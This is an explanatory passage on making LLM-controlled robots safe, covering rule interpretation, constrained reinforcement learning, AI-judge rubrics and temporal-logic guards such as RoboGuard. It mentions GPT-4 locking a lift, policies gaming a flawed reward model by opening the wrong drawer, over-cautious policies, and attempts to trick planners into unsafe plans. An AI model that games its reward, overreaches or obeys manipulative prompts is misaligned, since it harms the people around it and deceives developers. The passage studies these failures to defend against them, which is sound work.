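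Consistency is also easier to achieve than good judgement. The rule "Never hand anyone a knife" would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would stop a robot arm from passing a knife to someone who needs to chop onions. Anyone who revises rules to reduce disagreement should also check that the robot can still do its work.

Models can also misread what someone wants them to do with a rule, even when they recognize the hazard. In one of Jindal and colleagues' examples, the robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the user asks it to point to the items that "meet your constraints". The picture shows a climbing rope that is partly glowing and smoking. Before its extra training, the model correctly identified the rope as hot but pointed to it anyway, because it interpreted the request as asking for the items that the constraint describes. After the training, it pointed to the metal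 clips and rigging instead.

Legal theory has two main approaches to reading a rule. Textualists keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, while purposivists ask what the rule is for. Suppose the kitchen arm has the rule "never give a child a knife". A textualist would forbid it from handing over a plastic toy knife but allow it to hand over a metal skewer, and a purposivist would do the reverse. The planner can apply a rule's purpose, but the guard should generally apply the text so that an inspector can predict what the guard will do.

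Courts also have records of why lawmakers passed a rule and how earlier judges applied it. He and colleagues point out that AI constitutions lack such records. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe early attempts to build collections of past decisions that could guide an AI system in new cases, though they think current systems cannot make the complex value judgements that such reasoning requires. A simpler version is already practical for a robot, with each rule accompanied by a sentence about its purpose and a few decided cases, such as "toy knife: allowed" and "skewer: ask an adult". This adds little to a prompt, and people who later change the rule can test it on those cases.

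### Putting rules in order

Any constitution with more than a few rules will contain some that conflict. Asimov's laws are ranked to resolve such conflicts. A robot must obey people unless that would injure someone, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the higher laws. AutoRT puts self-protection above obedience for its own robots, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than to be harmed by a robot's refusal. It also drops the clause about inaction, which GPT-4 relied on to lock the lift.

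Asimov's own story *Runaround* (1942) shows how an order can fail. Two men on Mercury send an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the robot's drive to obey is weak, and its manufacturer has made its drive to protect itself unusually strong. Because there is danger near the pool, the robot approaches only until the laws of obedience and self-protection balance, then circles at that distance without reaching the pool or returning.

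The robot circles because it treats the laws as forces of different strengths and not as a strict order. If the order pulls it forward with a constant strength a, and the danger pushes it back with strength b/r at distance r, the two balance where

r = b/a.

A kitchen arm could get stuck in the same way, hovering just out of the cook's reach, if its software adds up scores for "deliver the spoon" and "keep away from people."

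Ranking the rules strictly avoids the stalemate. Asimov's robot would have gone to the pool, because obedience ranks above self-protection, and might have been destroyed. But a strict ranking doesn't account for how much is at stake. If "never risk burning anyone" ranks first and any risk counts, however small, the arm can never carry hot oil. The top rule therefore needs a threshold, such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed, so that lower rules can determine what the arm does within these limits.

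Ranking the rules also cannot settle a conflict within one rule. If the arm can keep the pan away from the child only by swinging it towards the cook, the ban on burning people counts against both movements. The designer has to decide in advance what the arm should do. For example, it could carry pans only along paths that leave it room to stop.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) applies legal reasoning to robots using defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for duties and permissions in which a rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. The system works out which rules apply and turns them into constraints on the robot's planner to prevent illegal actions. It is also designed to accept new rules while the robot is running.

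Suppose the kitchen arm has two rules:

1. Do not put a hot pan on the wooden counter.
2. If your grip is slipping, put down what you are holding at once.

If the second rule overrides the first, a slipping pan scorches the counter, which is much better than spilling oil. Not every legal device works as well on a robot. He and colleagues describe a principle under which courts give no effect to either of two provisions that truly contradict each other. A court can send the matter back to the legislature, but an arm that suspended both rules would have no instruction for handling the pan as it slid out of its grip.

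### One rule, from sentence to condition

Anyone in a kitchen can understand the rule "Don't point a knife at a person," but a safety filter needs it in a form that software can calculate.

The first step is to state when the rule applies. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) writes each safety rule as a condition and a prohibited action. Its example is "never touch a person while holding a knife" rather than "never touch a person", which would prevent a lot of harmless help. For the kitchen arm, the rule becomes "while holding a knife near a person, do not point it at them".

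"Near" and "point" then need numbers. Let p be the position of the knife's tip, u an arrow of length 1 along the blade from handle to tip, and c a point on someone's body. The engineer might decide that "near" means within 1.5 m of the tip and that "pointing at" means within 30° of the blade's direction. While the arm holds a knife, every visible point c within 1.5 m must then satisfy

u · (c − p) ≤ |c − p| cos 30°.

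The left side is the point's distance ahead of the tip, measured along the blade. Suppose the cook's hand is 80 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. The angle between the blade and the hand is about 21°, so the robot arm is breaking the rule and must turn the knife at least 9° further away. The condition has to cover every visible point, because the closest one might be an elbow off to the side while the blade points at the cook's chest.

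The condition must also hold throughout the movement, a requirement engineers can express in temporal logic. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores simulated robots against such conditions. It first selects those relevant to the task, since a rule about knives doesn't apply to wiping a table. A run counts as safe only if it satisfies all of them. If the knife briefly sweeps past the cook's hand at 21°, the whole run fails, even if the blade points at the floor the rest of the time.

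A simulator can supply the exact position of every object. In a real kitchen, the software must estimate p, u and c from cameras, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the formula's precision. If a fruit bowl hides the cook's hand, the software may have no visible points to check, and the arm will pass the safety check. The engineer needs another rule for when the cameras lose sight of someone, for example that the arm must lower the blade and wait.

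The condition also leaves out cases that the sentence covered. It applies only to the tip, so the arm could comply and still draw the edge across someone's fingers. It applies only to knives, so it doesn't cover a skewer or a broken glass unless the recognition system groups them with knives. It also doesn't cover a guest standing 2 m away, who is in little danger of being cut but may well object to having a knife pointed at them. The original rule exists partly because pointing a knife at people frightens them, which can't be expressed as an angle or a distance.

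In other cases the condition forbids too much. When the arm slices bread across the counter from the cook, the blade may point at the cook even though it is resting safely on the board. An exception for a blade in contact with the board would fix this, but the engineer would then have to consider what happens if the knife slips off the crust.

The sentence should therefore stay in the planner's constitution even after the condition goes into the filter. The filter can stop the knife from swinging towards the cook's hand, and the sentence still guides the planner to turn the blade away from the guest.

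## Training a robot policy on AI feedback

Putting the knife rule in the planner's prompt doesn't change how the VLA moves the arm. To change that, a developer has to turn the rule into numbers that reinforcement learning can use. For example, a vision-language model could score every camera frame, giving 0 if the blade points away from everyone, 0.5 if it points just past somebody, and 1 if it points straight at a person within reach. Training would then make movements that lead to high scores less likely.

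The developer must decide how to combine the scores for many rules, how to weigh safety against finishing the task, and how far to trust the scoring model.

### Two forerunners in language models

Chatbot developers had to combine scores for many rules before robot developers did. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the instructions that researchers write for human labellers. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a short apology might score 7, each fault, such as judgemental language, might lower the score by a point, and any forbidden content might reduce it to 1.

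The method breaks such instructions into simple statements about an answer, such as "the response is judgemental". OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that a fixed language model grades each answer against these statements. A linear formula then turns the grades into a reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where gᵢ is the grade for statement i and wᵢ its weight. OpenAI fitted the weights on a small set of good and bad answers. The trained models were about as safe as models trained on human feedback and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also warned that the method reduces human oversight and can amplify the grader's biases.

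Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, such as factuality and low toxicity. People clearly preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained with a single preference model. Separate models also make faults in the data easier to find. When Williams fitted each principle's weight to human preferences, the principle against flattery got a negative weight because people had tended to choose the more flattering answers. A developer can correct that weight by hand without collecting new feedback.

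Williams tried several ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum and taking only the worst score, and found no clear difference between them. The choice may matter more for robots, because with a weighted sum, high scores for a quick and tidy delivery could offset a low score for causing a burn.

### A budget for unsafe behaviour

The simplest way to train a robot for both safety and success is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each safety violation. The designer then has to guess the right penalty. If delivering the pan earns 11 points and touching the cook loses 10, a policy that can deliver the pan only by brushing against the cook still gains 1 point by doing so.

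Constrained training keeps the two aims apart. It still maximises the expected sum of discounted task rewards, here called J_r, but it adds up safety costs separately. If cₜ is the safety cost at step t, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the policy must also satisfy

J_c = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b,

where E means the average over runs and b is the safety budget. The usual method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, combines these into one quantity,

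J_r − λ(J_c − b),

in which λ works as a price on unsafe behaviour. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − b)).

The price rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls when it has budget to spare. The constant α sets how fast.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a VLA for a mobile robot with an arm. The robot practised in simulated homes, where it had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. Code in the simulator supplied the costs, so the experiment tested constrained training without an AI judge. The code recorded a violation when the robot

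- collided in a tight corner,
- hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see,
- disturbed fragile items near its target,
- knocked down something precariously balanced, such as a knife on a table edge, or
- touched dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

The team limited violations to 20% of the number committed by a similar policy trained only to succeed. For finding objects, the limit was about 2.3 violations per run. With α set to 0.035, a policy averaging 12.3 violations, 10 over the limit, would increase the penalty per violation by 0.35 in one update.

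| Simulated task | Trained for success only: success rate | Violations per run | SafeVLA: success rate | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.36 | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.08 | 92.8% | 0.37 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5% | 43.36 | 63.7% | 8.08 |

Total violations across the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and the average success rate rose by about three percentage points. Among the policies that met the same limit on violations, the one trained with the adjustable penalty succeeded more often than those trained with fixed penalties.

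The training scenes mattered as much as the method. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, it had no chance to learn to avoid them. It averaged 5.01 violations when finding objects, and its success rate dropped to 64.5%.

The SafeVLA policy also failed more safely. In tasks that the team had made practically impossible, the policy trained only for success averaged 71.68 violations per run, often because it collided with the same objects repeatedly. The SafeVLA policy averaged 2.20 and tended to stop after a short, careful search. The team also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object, but they reported no failure rates.

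### Why a limit on the average doesn't limit each run

The SafeVLA policy stayed within its limit on violations when finding objects, but still averaged 1.85 violations per run. The limit applies to the average over all runs, so any single run can exceed it.

Suppose a kitchen arm has a budget of 0.1 contacts between a hot pan and a person per run, on average. It would meet this budget over 100 runs even if the pan touched someone ten times in one run, as long as the other 99 had no contacts. Zhang and colleagues also count every violation as 1 regardless of severity, so bumping a wall counts the same as touching a lit stove. They name severity weights as future work.

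They also suggest limiting conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs. In the kitchen example, the worst 5% of runs are the one with ten contacts and four with none, so they average 2 contacts. A limit of 0.1 would rule out the policy.

A budget of zero would forbid violations in theory, since the average can be zero only if no run has a violation. But training estimates that average from a limited number of runs, and a policy with no violations in 1,000 runs could still have them in about 0.3% of runs. With a zero budget, the penalty weight λ can never fall, so every violation in training would permanently push the policy towards doing less.

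*VLSA* (2025) also points out that reinforcement learning usually makes safety only a soft objective, so the robot still needs enforced limits at work.

### Scoring each frame with a rubric

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) keeps reinforcement learning but replaces the single penalty for unsafe behaviour with an estimate, at each moment, of whether the robot can still stay safe. An AI judge supplies the safety signal.

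The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. For a small wheeled robot, it answers five questions about each camera frame with scores from 0 (no danger) to 1 (most dangerous). Written descriptions fix the levels between. For distance, 0.3 means that an obstacle is visible but comfortably far away, and 0.6 means that it fills a noticeable part of the picture. The severity of the frame, ρ, is the weighted sum of the scores:

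ρ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + w₅v₅.

The weights below are the published ones, and the scores describe an invented frame in which the robot is approaching a chair.

| Question | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Is the robot heading towards it? | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Is the robot touching it or about to? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Could part of an obstacle be out of view? | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
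| How little room is left to get round it? | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 19 | | 6.6 |

Tayal and Nambi chose to ask separate questions about the frame instead of asking for a single safety rating from 1 to 10. A single rating mixes distance, direction and free space, and its scale tends to change from scene to scene. Separate questions also let a developer who finds a bad score see which question needs rewriting.

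A severity of 6.6 out of 19 doesn't yet show whether the frame is safe. To calibrate the scores, the method uses one yes-or-no label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. It copies this label to every frame of the run and fits the formula

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aρ + b)),

where b is now a fitted constant and not the budget. The safety margin is then

ℓ = −(aρ + b),

which is positive for frames that look safe and negative for the rest. With the invented constants a = 0.5 and b = −4, the example frame has a 33% chance of being unsafe and a margin of 0.7. If the contact score rose from 0 to 0.6, the severity would be 9.6, the chance 69% and the margin −0.8.

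Copying one label to a whole run saves a lot of work but makes the labels crude. If a robot drives safely for ten seconds and then hits a chair, the formula treats all ten seconds as unsafe.

### Learning whether safety can still be kept

A frame can look safe when an accident is already unavoidable. Suppose the kitchen arm is moving a hot pan at 0.5 m/s towards the cook's resting hand, 10 cm away, with no room to swerve. The pan hasn't touched the hand yet, but the arm needs 12.5 cm to stop at that speed.

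Control engineers handle such cases with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a machine can still avoid every violation. Each state gets the value

V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of γᵗℓ(sₜ)].

The formula takes the worst margin along each possible future and picks the policy for which it is highest. If V is negative, every policy eventually breaks the limit. Because the formula scores a policy only by its worst moment, a hundred safe moments can't outweigh a collision, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards over time.

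Classical reachability needs an exact model of how the machine moves. Tayal and Nambi instead train a neural network, the safety critic, to estimate the value from experience. For an observation o and action a, followed by o′ and a′, the critic learns to match

Q(o, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(o) + γ min{ℓ(o), Q(o′, a′)}.

In the frame with the chair, the margin was 0.7. If the critic's estimate for the next step is −0.2 and γ is 0.95, the published value for the wheeled robot, then

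Q = 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × (−0.2) = −0.155.

The robot is still clear of the chair, but the critic marks the action as unsafe.

In theory, a′ should be the safest action available at the next step. For robots with continuous movements, the method uses the policy's own next action instead. The critic therefore estimates whether the current policy will stay safe, a stricter test than whether some policy could.

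### Switching between the task and recovery

A gate compares the critic's value with a small threshold δ. If Q is above δ, training improves the policy only on the task. If Q is at or below δ, training ignores the task and pushes the policy towards actions with a higher safety value. The quantity that training minimises is

L = ζ L_reward + β(1 − ζ) L_safety, with L_safety = −Q,

where ζ is 1 for a safe step and 0 otherwise. The example frame has Q = −0.155, and the threshold for the wheeled robot is 0.1, so only the safety term applies.

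The weight β rises when the average cost exceeds a budget, as λ does in SafeVLA:

β ← β + η(average cost − budget),

limited to between 0.5 and 15. The constant η sets the step size. The important difference is where each one applies. In SafeVLA, λ affects every update, and a high price can make the robot timid even in an empty room. In ShieldVLA, β affects only steps that the critic has flagged.

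After training, the robot runs the VLA without the judge, the critic or the gate. It is therefore as fast as before, but the "shield" in ShieldVLA's name exists only during training. Developers can also train a policy with a real safety filter switched on, which ShieldVLA does not do.

### Results in five simulated environments

Tayal and Nambi compared their method with SafeVLA in five environments, all simulated:

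- a car seen from above that steers round circular obstacles,
- a small wheeled robot that drives to a coloured ball past an obstacle,
- SafeVLA's task of finding something in a home,
- SafeVLA's task of fetching an object, and
- a robot arm that reaches for a target on a table without touching an upright cylinder.

They counted only safe successes. This measure is stricter than the success rate Zhang and colleagues used, which helps explain why SafeVLA scores 59% here on the task of finding something.

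| Environment | SafeVLA: safe success | Safety cost per run | ShieldVLA: safe success | Safety cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
| Driving to a ball | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Finding something | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Fetching an object | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Reaching with an arm | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

The paper reports 57% lower safety cost and a success rate 0.13 higher on average. The success figure matches the results above, but the 57% looks slightly too high, since the reductions in the five environments average 47% and the total cost across them falls by 55%. The improvement is still large and appears in every environment.

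The absolute numbers are much less reassuring. Even in the best result, the robot fails or breaks a safety limit in about a third of runs. In the arm task, which is closest to a kitchen arm's work, it does so in more than half.

### How much the AI judge contributes

ShieldVLA combines an AI judge, a critic and a gate, so its results don't show which part helps. Tayal and Nambi tested the gate separately on the ball task. They kept the same critic and judge but replaced the gate with a penalty that used the critic's value throughout training. Safe success fell from 54% to 33%, and the cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80. This is good evidence that the gate helps, though it comes from only one environment.

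Another test replaced the judge's scores with a plain collision signal, +1 for safe and −5 for a collision.

| Environment | Collision signal: safe success | Safety cost per run | AI judge: safe success | Safety cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a ball | 31% | 2.80 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Finding something | 65% | 1.60 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Fetching an object | 60% | 7.14 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Reaching with an arm | 25% | 1.20 | 45% | 3.50 |

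In the ball and arm tasks, the judge clearly helped the robot complete the task, but the collision signal produced less than half the safety cost because it made the robot too cautious to reach many goals. In the fetching task, the robot succeeded more often with the collision signal but had a lower safety cost with the judge.

The collision signal also gave a lower cost than SafeVLA in all four environments, so most of the reduction in unsafe behaviour may come from the critic and the gate. The judge's graded scores seem to help mainly by showing how far the robot is from danger, so it doesn't have to avoid everything.

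The judge was weak as measured by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe frame a worse score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gives 1. In the task of finding something, the judge's AUROC was 0.548, although the crude labels may partly explain the low figure. On frames from the ball task before any contact, it was 0.608 at best. A version of the judge with a quarter of the parameters had an even lower AUROC, but a policy trained on its scores had nearly the same results, with 56% safe success and a cost of 7.59.

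A stronger judge might do better. In the car environment, replacing the judge's scores with exact distances from the simulator raised safe success from 32% to 38%. This comparison was not available in more complicated scenes.

### Practising inside a video model

ShieldVLA's robots learned partly by getting into danger in a simulator, where this was harmless. An engineer would need a simulator of each new workplace to repeat this. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera would show after each movement. The policy tries 16 possible courses of action in these predicted videos. One model scores progress on the task, and another predicts the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step.

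SafeDojo then trains the policy with a limit on risk and a penalty weight, as SafeVLA does, but it measures a run's risk as the average over the 16 riskiest steps. A short dangerous moment in a long run therefore counts for more. For example, if a 200-step run has 16 steps with a collision risk of 0.9 and no risk elsewhere, the ordinary average is 0.07, while SafeDojo's measure is 0.9.

In simulated tests with obstacles close to the target, SafeDojo's safe success rate averaged 53.25%, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. With obstacles in new places along the arm's path, the two were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.5%. On a real robot, SafeDojo reached 70% over five tasks, though with few trials. Every collision used in training came from simulation, so the real robot needed no unsafe practice.

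The collision predictor learned from yes-or-no collision labels, so it doesn't measure force or near misses. Errors in the predicted video also build up over long movements. At the end of training, the predicted cost was 0.101, below the budget of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* notes that this doesn't show the robot meets its safety limit in actual use.

### When the judge is wrong

A developer would normally check that the judge scores successes above failures and that the success rate rises during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training can pass both checks and still make a robot worse in an important way.

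In one experiment, a simulated robot was trained to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scores video of each attempt. Training raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and hardly changed how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. On a real arm, policies trained with the reward model opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training.

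The reward model was barely better than chance at telling successes from attempts on the wrong drawer, with an AUROC of 0.539. Its AUROC for telling successes from all failures was much higher, at 0.850, because most failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains the result. When training keeps the new policy close to the old one, the ideal outcome is

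new probability of a run ∝ old probability × e^(score/T),

where a larger T means a smaller change. Suppose a user asks the kitchen arm to turn off the front burner. At first it turns the right knob in 15% of runs and the wrong knob in 15%, and does nothing useful in the other 70%. If the judge gives both knobs a score of 0.8 and useless runs 0.2, and T is 0.6, then both the right and the wrong knob rise to about 27%. (These numbers are invented.) The developer sees success nearly double, while the arm also turns the wrong knob nearly twice as often.

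A developer can therefore run a test before training by collecting many attempts from the untrained policy, sorting them by type of failure, and comparing the judge's scores. Any dangerous failure that scores above the attempts it could replace is likely to become more common. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would cause trouble in a stacking task. In that arrangement, the share of runs in which the robot stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%, while it did not rise in the other two.

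To correct this, they redrew each video before scoring it, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the real arm opened the wrong drawer in only 10.8% of trials. A safety judge couldn't use this method unchanged, because the redrawn video would also hide a glass that the arm had knocked over.

Judges can also give different verdicts when the same goal is reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models the same recording of a robot with different wordings of its goal, such as "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Qwen3-VL-8B, the judge in ShieldVLA, switched between failure and success on 15% to 26% of recordings, depending on how much the wording changed. Models trained to score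 robots did so on 3% to 11%. Larger general models weren't reliably better.

ShieldVLA uses the same wording in its questions for every frame, so differences in wording can't make its scores vary. The wording could still bias all the scores. A developer can check for this by rewording the rubric and scoring the same frames again.

The direction of an error also matters, because marks that are too low slow down learning, while marks that are too high reinforce the wrong behaviour. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier Google DeepMind model, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer as asked. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from an AI judge rose throughout training even though the robot never completed its task.

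*VLAW* (2026) reduces such errors by counting a run as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. A safety judge similarly needs to count doubtful frames as unsafe. For the kitchen arm, this would mean fewer missed dangers but more needless stops.

### Hazards outside the rubric

A policy trained on a rubric learns to avoid what the rubric describes. The five questions for the wheeled robot are all about obstacles. If a developer used them for a kitchen arm, a cold saucepan lid and a pan of hot oil at the same distance would get similar scores. The VLA may have learned about other hazards from its earlier training on text and images, though robot training can erase some of that knowledge.

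Tayal and Nambi extend a rubric by finding pairs of frames in which the judge scored the unsafe one as safer, showing them to a larger model, and asking it for a question that would have distinguished the two frames. For the wheeled robot, the larger model proposed asking how near the robot is to an obstacle's edge and how far the obstacle overlaps the space the robot occupies. With these two additions, the judge's AUROC before contact rose from 0.512 to 0.608.

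This works only for hazards that have already led to an unsafe label. If nobody recorded the frayed oven glove as a hazard, the process has no pair of frames from which to learn about it. Some dangers also don't show in a single frame, such as a pan moving too fast, a gripper pressing too hard or a hot hob. A kitchen arm would need measurements of speed, force and temperature alongside the judge's scores.

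### Too much caution

Stricter training eventually makes the policy less useful. In the car environment, raising ShieldVLA's threshold δ from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the safety cost from 0.82 to 0.08 but also lowered success from 46% to 41%. At 0.20, success fell to 37%. The lowest threshold, zero, was worse than 0.05 on both measures, so some margin was useful.

Tayal and Nambi also tested a learned safety filter called VisionCBF. When the robot had to find something in a home, VisionCBF had a lower safety cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 compared with 1.44), but its safe success rate was only 24%, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA. Judging the two by violations alone would therefore favor VisionCBF, even though the robot rarely did its job with that filter.

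A developer can choose the kitchen arm's threshold by deciding which mistakes are acceptable. Stopping too early with an empty plate wastes a few seconds, so a low threshold is enough. A hot pan justifies a higher threshold, provided the arm has learned to put the pan down.

### Outside the training conditions

Trained safety often survives modest changes. When Tayal and Nambi changed both colours and lighting in the ball task, ShieldVLA's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 and SafeVLA's from 14.6 to 22.7. In the object-finding task, ShieldVLA's cost fell. They attribute this to the critic becoming more cautious when a scene looks unfamiliar. But the robot runs without the critic, so the explanation doesn't fit their description of the method.

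Zhang and colleagues found less consistent results with SafeVLA. New colours on walls, floors and other surfaces raised the number of violations when fetching an object from about 9 to 15.3 per run, while new materials on the objects made little difference. They also tested five kinds of violation that GPT-4 had proposed after training, such as hitting walls or making objects fall. SafeVLA averaged 0.53 of these violations per run, compared with 11.14 for the policy trained only for success. However, the original five categories already covered at least 95% of the same events, so this is weak evidence that the safety extends to new hazards.

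None of these tests gives a guarantee. Reachability theory includes a proof that the critic's values converge to the correct ones, but the proof assumes an exact value for every possible state, so it doesn't cover a neural network trained on limited data. Tayal and Nambi describe all their safety claims as empirical. The critic also learns the edge of the safe region only where the robot has been near it. If dangerous moments are very rare in training, the threshold δ is little more than a guess.

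To move to a real robot, the developer would have to recalibrate the judge's scores on real camera images and choose a new threshold. For the kitchen arm, this would require recordings of hot pans close to people. The developer could record a cold pan and a dummy instead, but would still have to check that the judge gives similar scores when the pan is steaming and the child is moving.

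## Checking instructions, plans and execution against the rules

If a plan would have the kitchen arm bring a knife to four-year-old Sam, the guard has to stop the plan before the arm moves. The guard starts with rules in ordinary language and must determine what they forbid in this kitchen, with these people in it.

### From general rules to rules for one room

In RoboGuard, the rule layer mentioned earlier that uses AI, a language model first writes rules for the current scene, and ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against them (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

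Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard a short list of general rules and a description of the commands the robot can carry out. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software supplies a text map of the scene. The map shows places, objects and people, which places connect, and what the robot can reach from each place. For the kitchen arm, it might list the hob, the counter and the table, with a hot pan on the hob and Sam at the table.

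The language model reasons step by step about how each general rule applies to the map, then writes down the resulting restrictions and the reason for each. It might conclude from the rule "do not physically harm anyone" and Sam's position that the arm must not put the hot pan on the table. If Sam moves to the counter, the map changes and the model writes a different restriction.

Ravichandran and colleagues call this the "root-of-trust" model and never give it the user's request, so that nobody can prompt it to ignore a rule.

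### Checking a plan with temporal logic

The model writes its restrictions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of RoboGuard's own examples is

G(!goto(region_1)).

G means "always" and ! means "not", so the formula forbids the robot from going to region 1 at any step. The rest of the formula combines one of the robot's commands with a place on the map. RoboGuard builds all its terms this way, so a robot with one command and two places has only two possible terms. The formulas and the plan therefore use the same terms, which lets software compare them.

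Two more symbols are enough for many kitchen rules. F means "at some later point", and → means "if … then". The rule that the arm must not leave the hob on becomes

G(turn_on(hob) → F(turn_off(hob))).

To check a plan, the software converts the formulas into an automaton, a set of states in which each action determines the next state. The automaton for the hob rule needs two states, "nothing left to do" and "hob still to be turned off". Turning the hob on moves it to the second state, and turning the hob off moves it back. The plan "turn on the hob, stir the sauce, turn off the hob" ends in the first state and passes. Without the last step, it ends in the second state and fails. For a ban, such as never giving Sam a knife, the automaton has a "rule broken" state, and no later action can move it out of that state.

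If the plan passes, the robot receives it unchanged; otherwise, the algorithm returns the safety formulas in its place. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not establish that the formulas are the right ones, so a dangerous plan can pass if the language model overlooks a hazard.

Rejecting the whole plan can also be wasteful. If the cook asks the arm to chop the onions and then give Sam the knife, the chopping is harmless. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* describes a guard that discards only the unsafe part of an instruction and completes the rest. Such a guard then has to check the shortened plan, because a later step may depend on the one it removed.

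### How well RoboGuard worked

Ravichandran and colleagues ran more than 1,500 simulated evaluations with a planner for a wheeled robot, on maps of small indoor, large indoor and outdoor sites. They added and removed places and objects so that RoboGuard had to work out new restrictions. When someone tried to trick the planner, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from over 92% to below 3% in the main comparison. It let through every harmless task, such as finding somewhere to sit.

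With RoboGuard running on a real wheeled robot, none of the harmful plans went ahead and all ten harmless tasks did. In one run, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. As soon as the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a rule that kept the robot from driving at them. This is how the system should work, but it means RoboGuard protects only people who are on the map.

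The remaining failures in simulation occurred because the language model missed some restrictions that involved a complicated order of events or depended on an object's second use, such as a hammer's use as a weapon. In a separate test, unsafe plans got through 4.3% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 12.8% without it.

RoboGuard also worked with other sets of rules. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule, since the robot's job is to find people, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. For a construction-site robot, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas. RoboGuard let through only one unsafe plan in the two sets of tests.

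Temporal logic suits rules about which actions the robot takes and in what order, but it is less suited to rules about speed and momentum. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest using another formal language for those. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a method that derives motion limits directly from camera images. A vision-language model infers the restrictions, and a barrier function enforces them.

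### Wrong formulas and hidden steps

A language model can understand a rule and still write the formula incorrectly. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models often translate a requirement correctly when its trigger, its response and its time span are clear. For one requirement, though, they often wrote the if-then in the wrong direction. Suppose the kitchen arm may run the blender only with the lid on. The correct formula is

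G(turn_on(blender) → lid_on).

The reversed formula, G(lid_on → turn_on(blender)), allows the blender to run without its lid and requires the arm to turn the blender on whenever the lid is in place. An engineer can catch this kind of mistake by testing each new formula on a few short plans already known to follow or break the intended rule.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that chooses from fixed answers to a set of questions and builds the formula from its choices, without using free text. On three benchmarks, it was at least as accurate as the best language models that run locally and used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. This would help a guard that has to run on the robot's own computer, although a well-formed formula can still express the wrong rule.

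Even a correct formula can fail to keep a robot safe if the plan leaves out some of what the robot will do. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never enter a construction area, C. The planner proposes one action, goto(hall). This satisfies the formula G(!goto(C)) because the plan doesn't mention C, but the navigation software then chooses a route through C.

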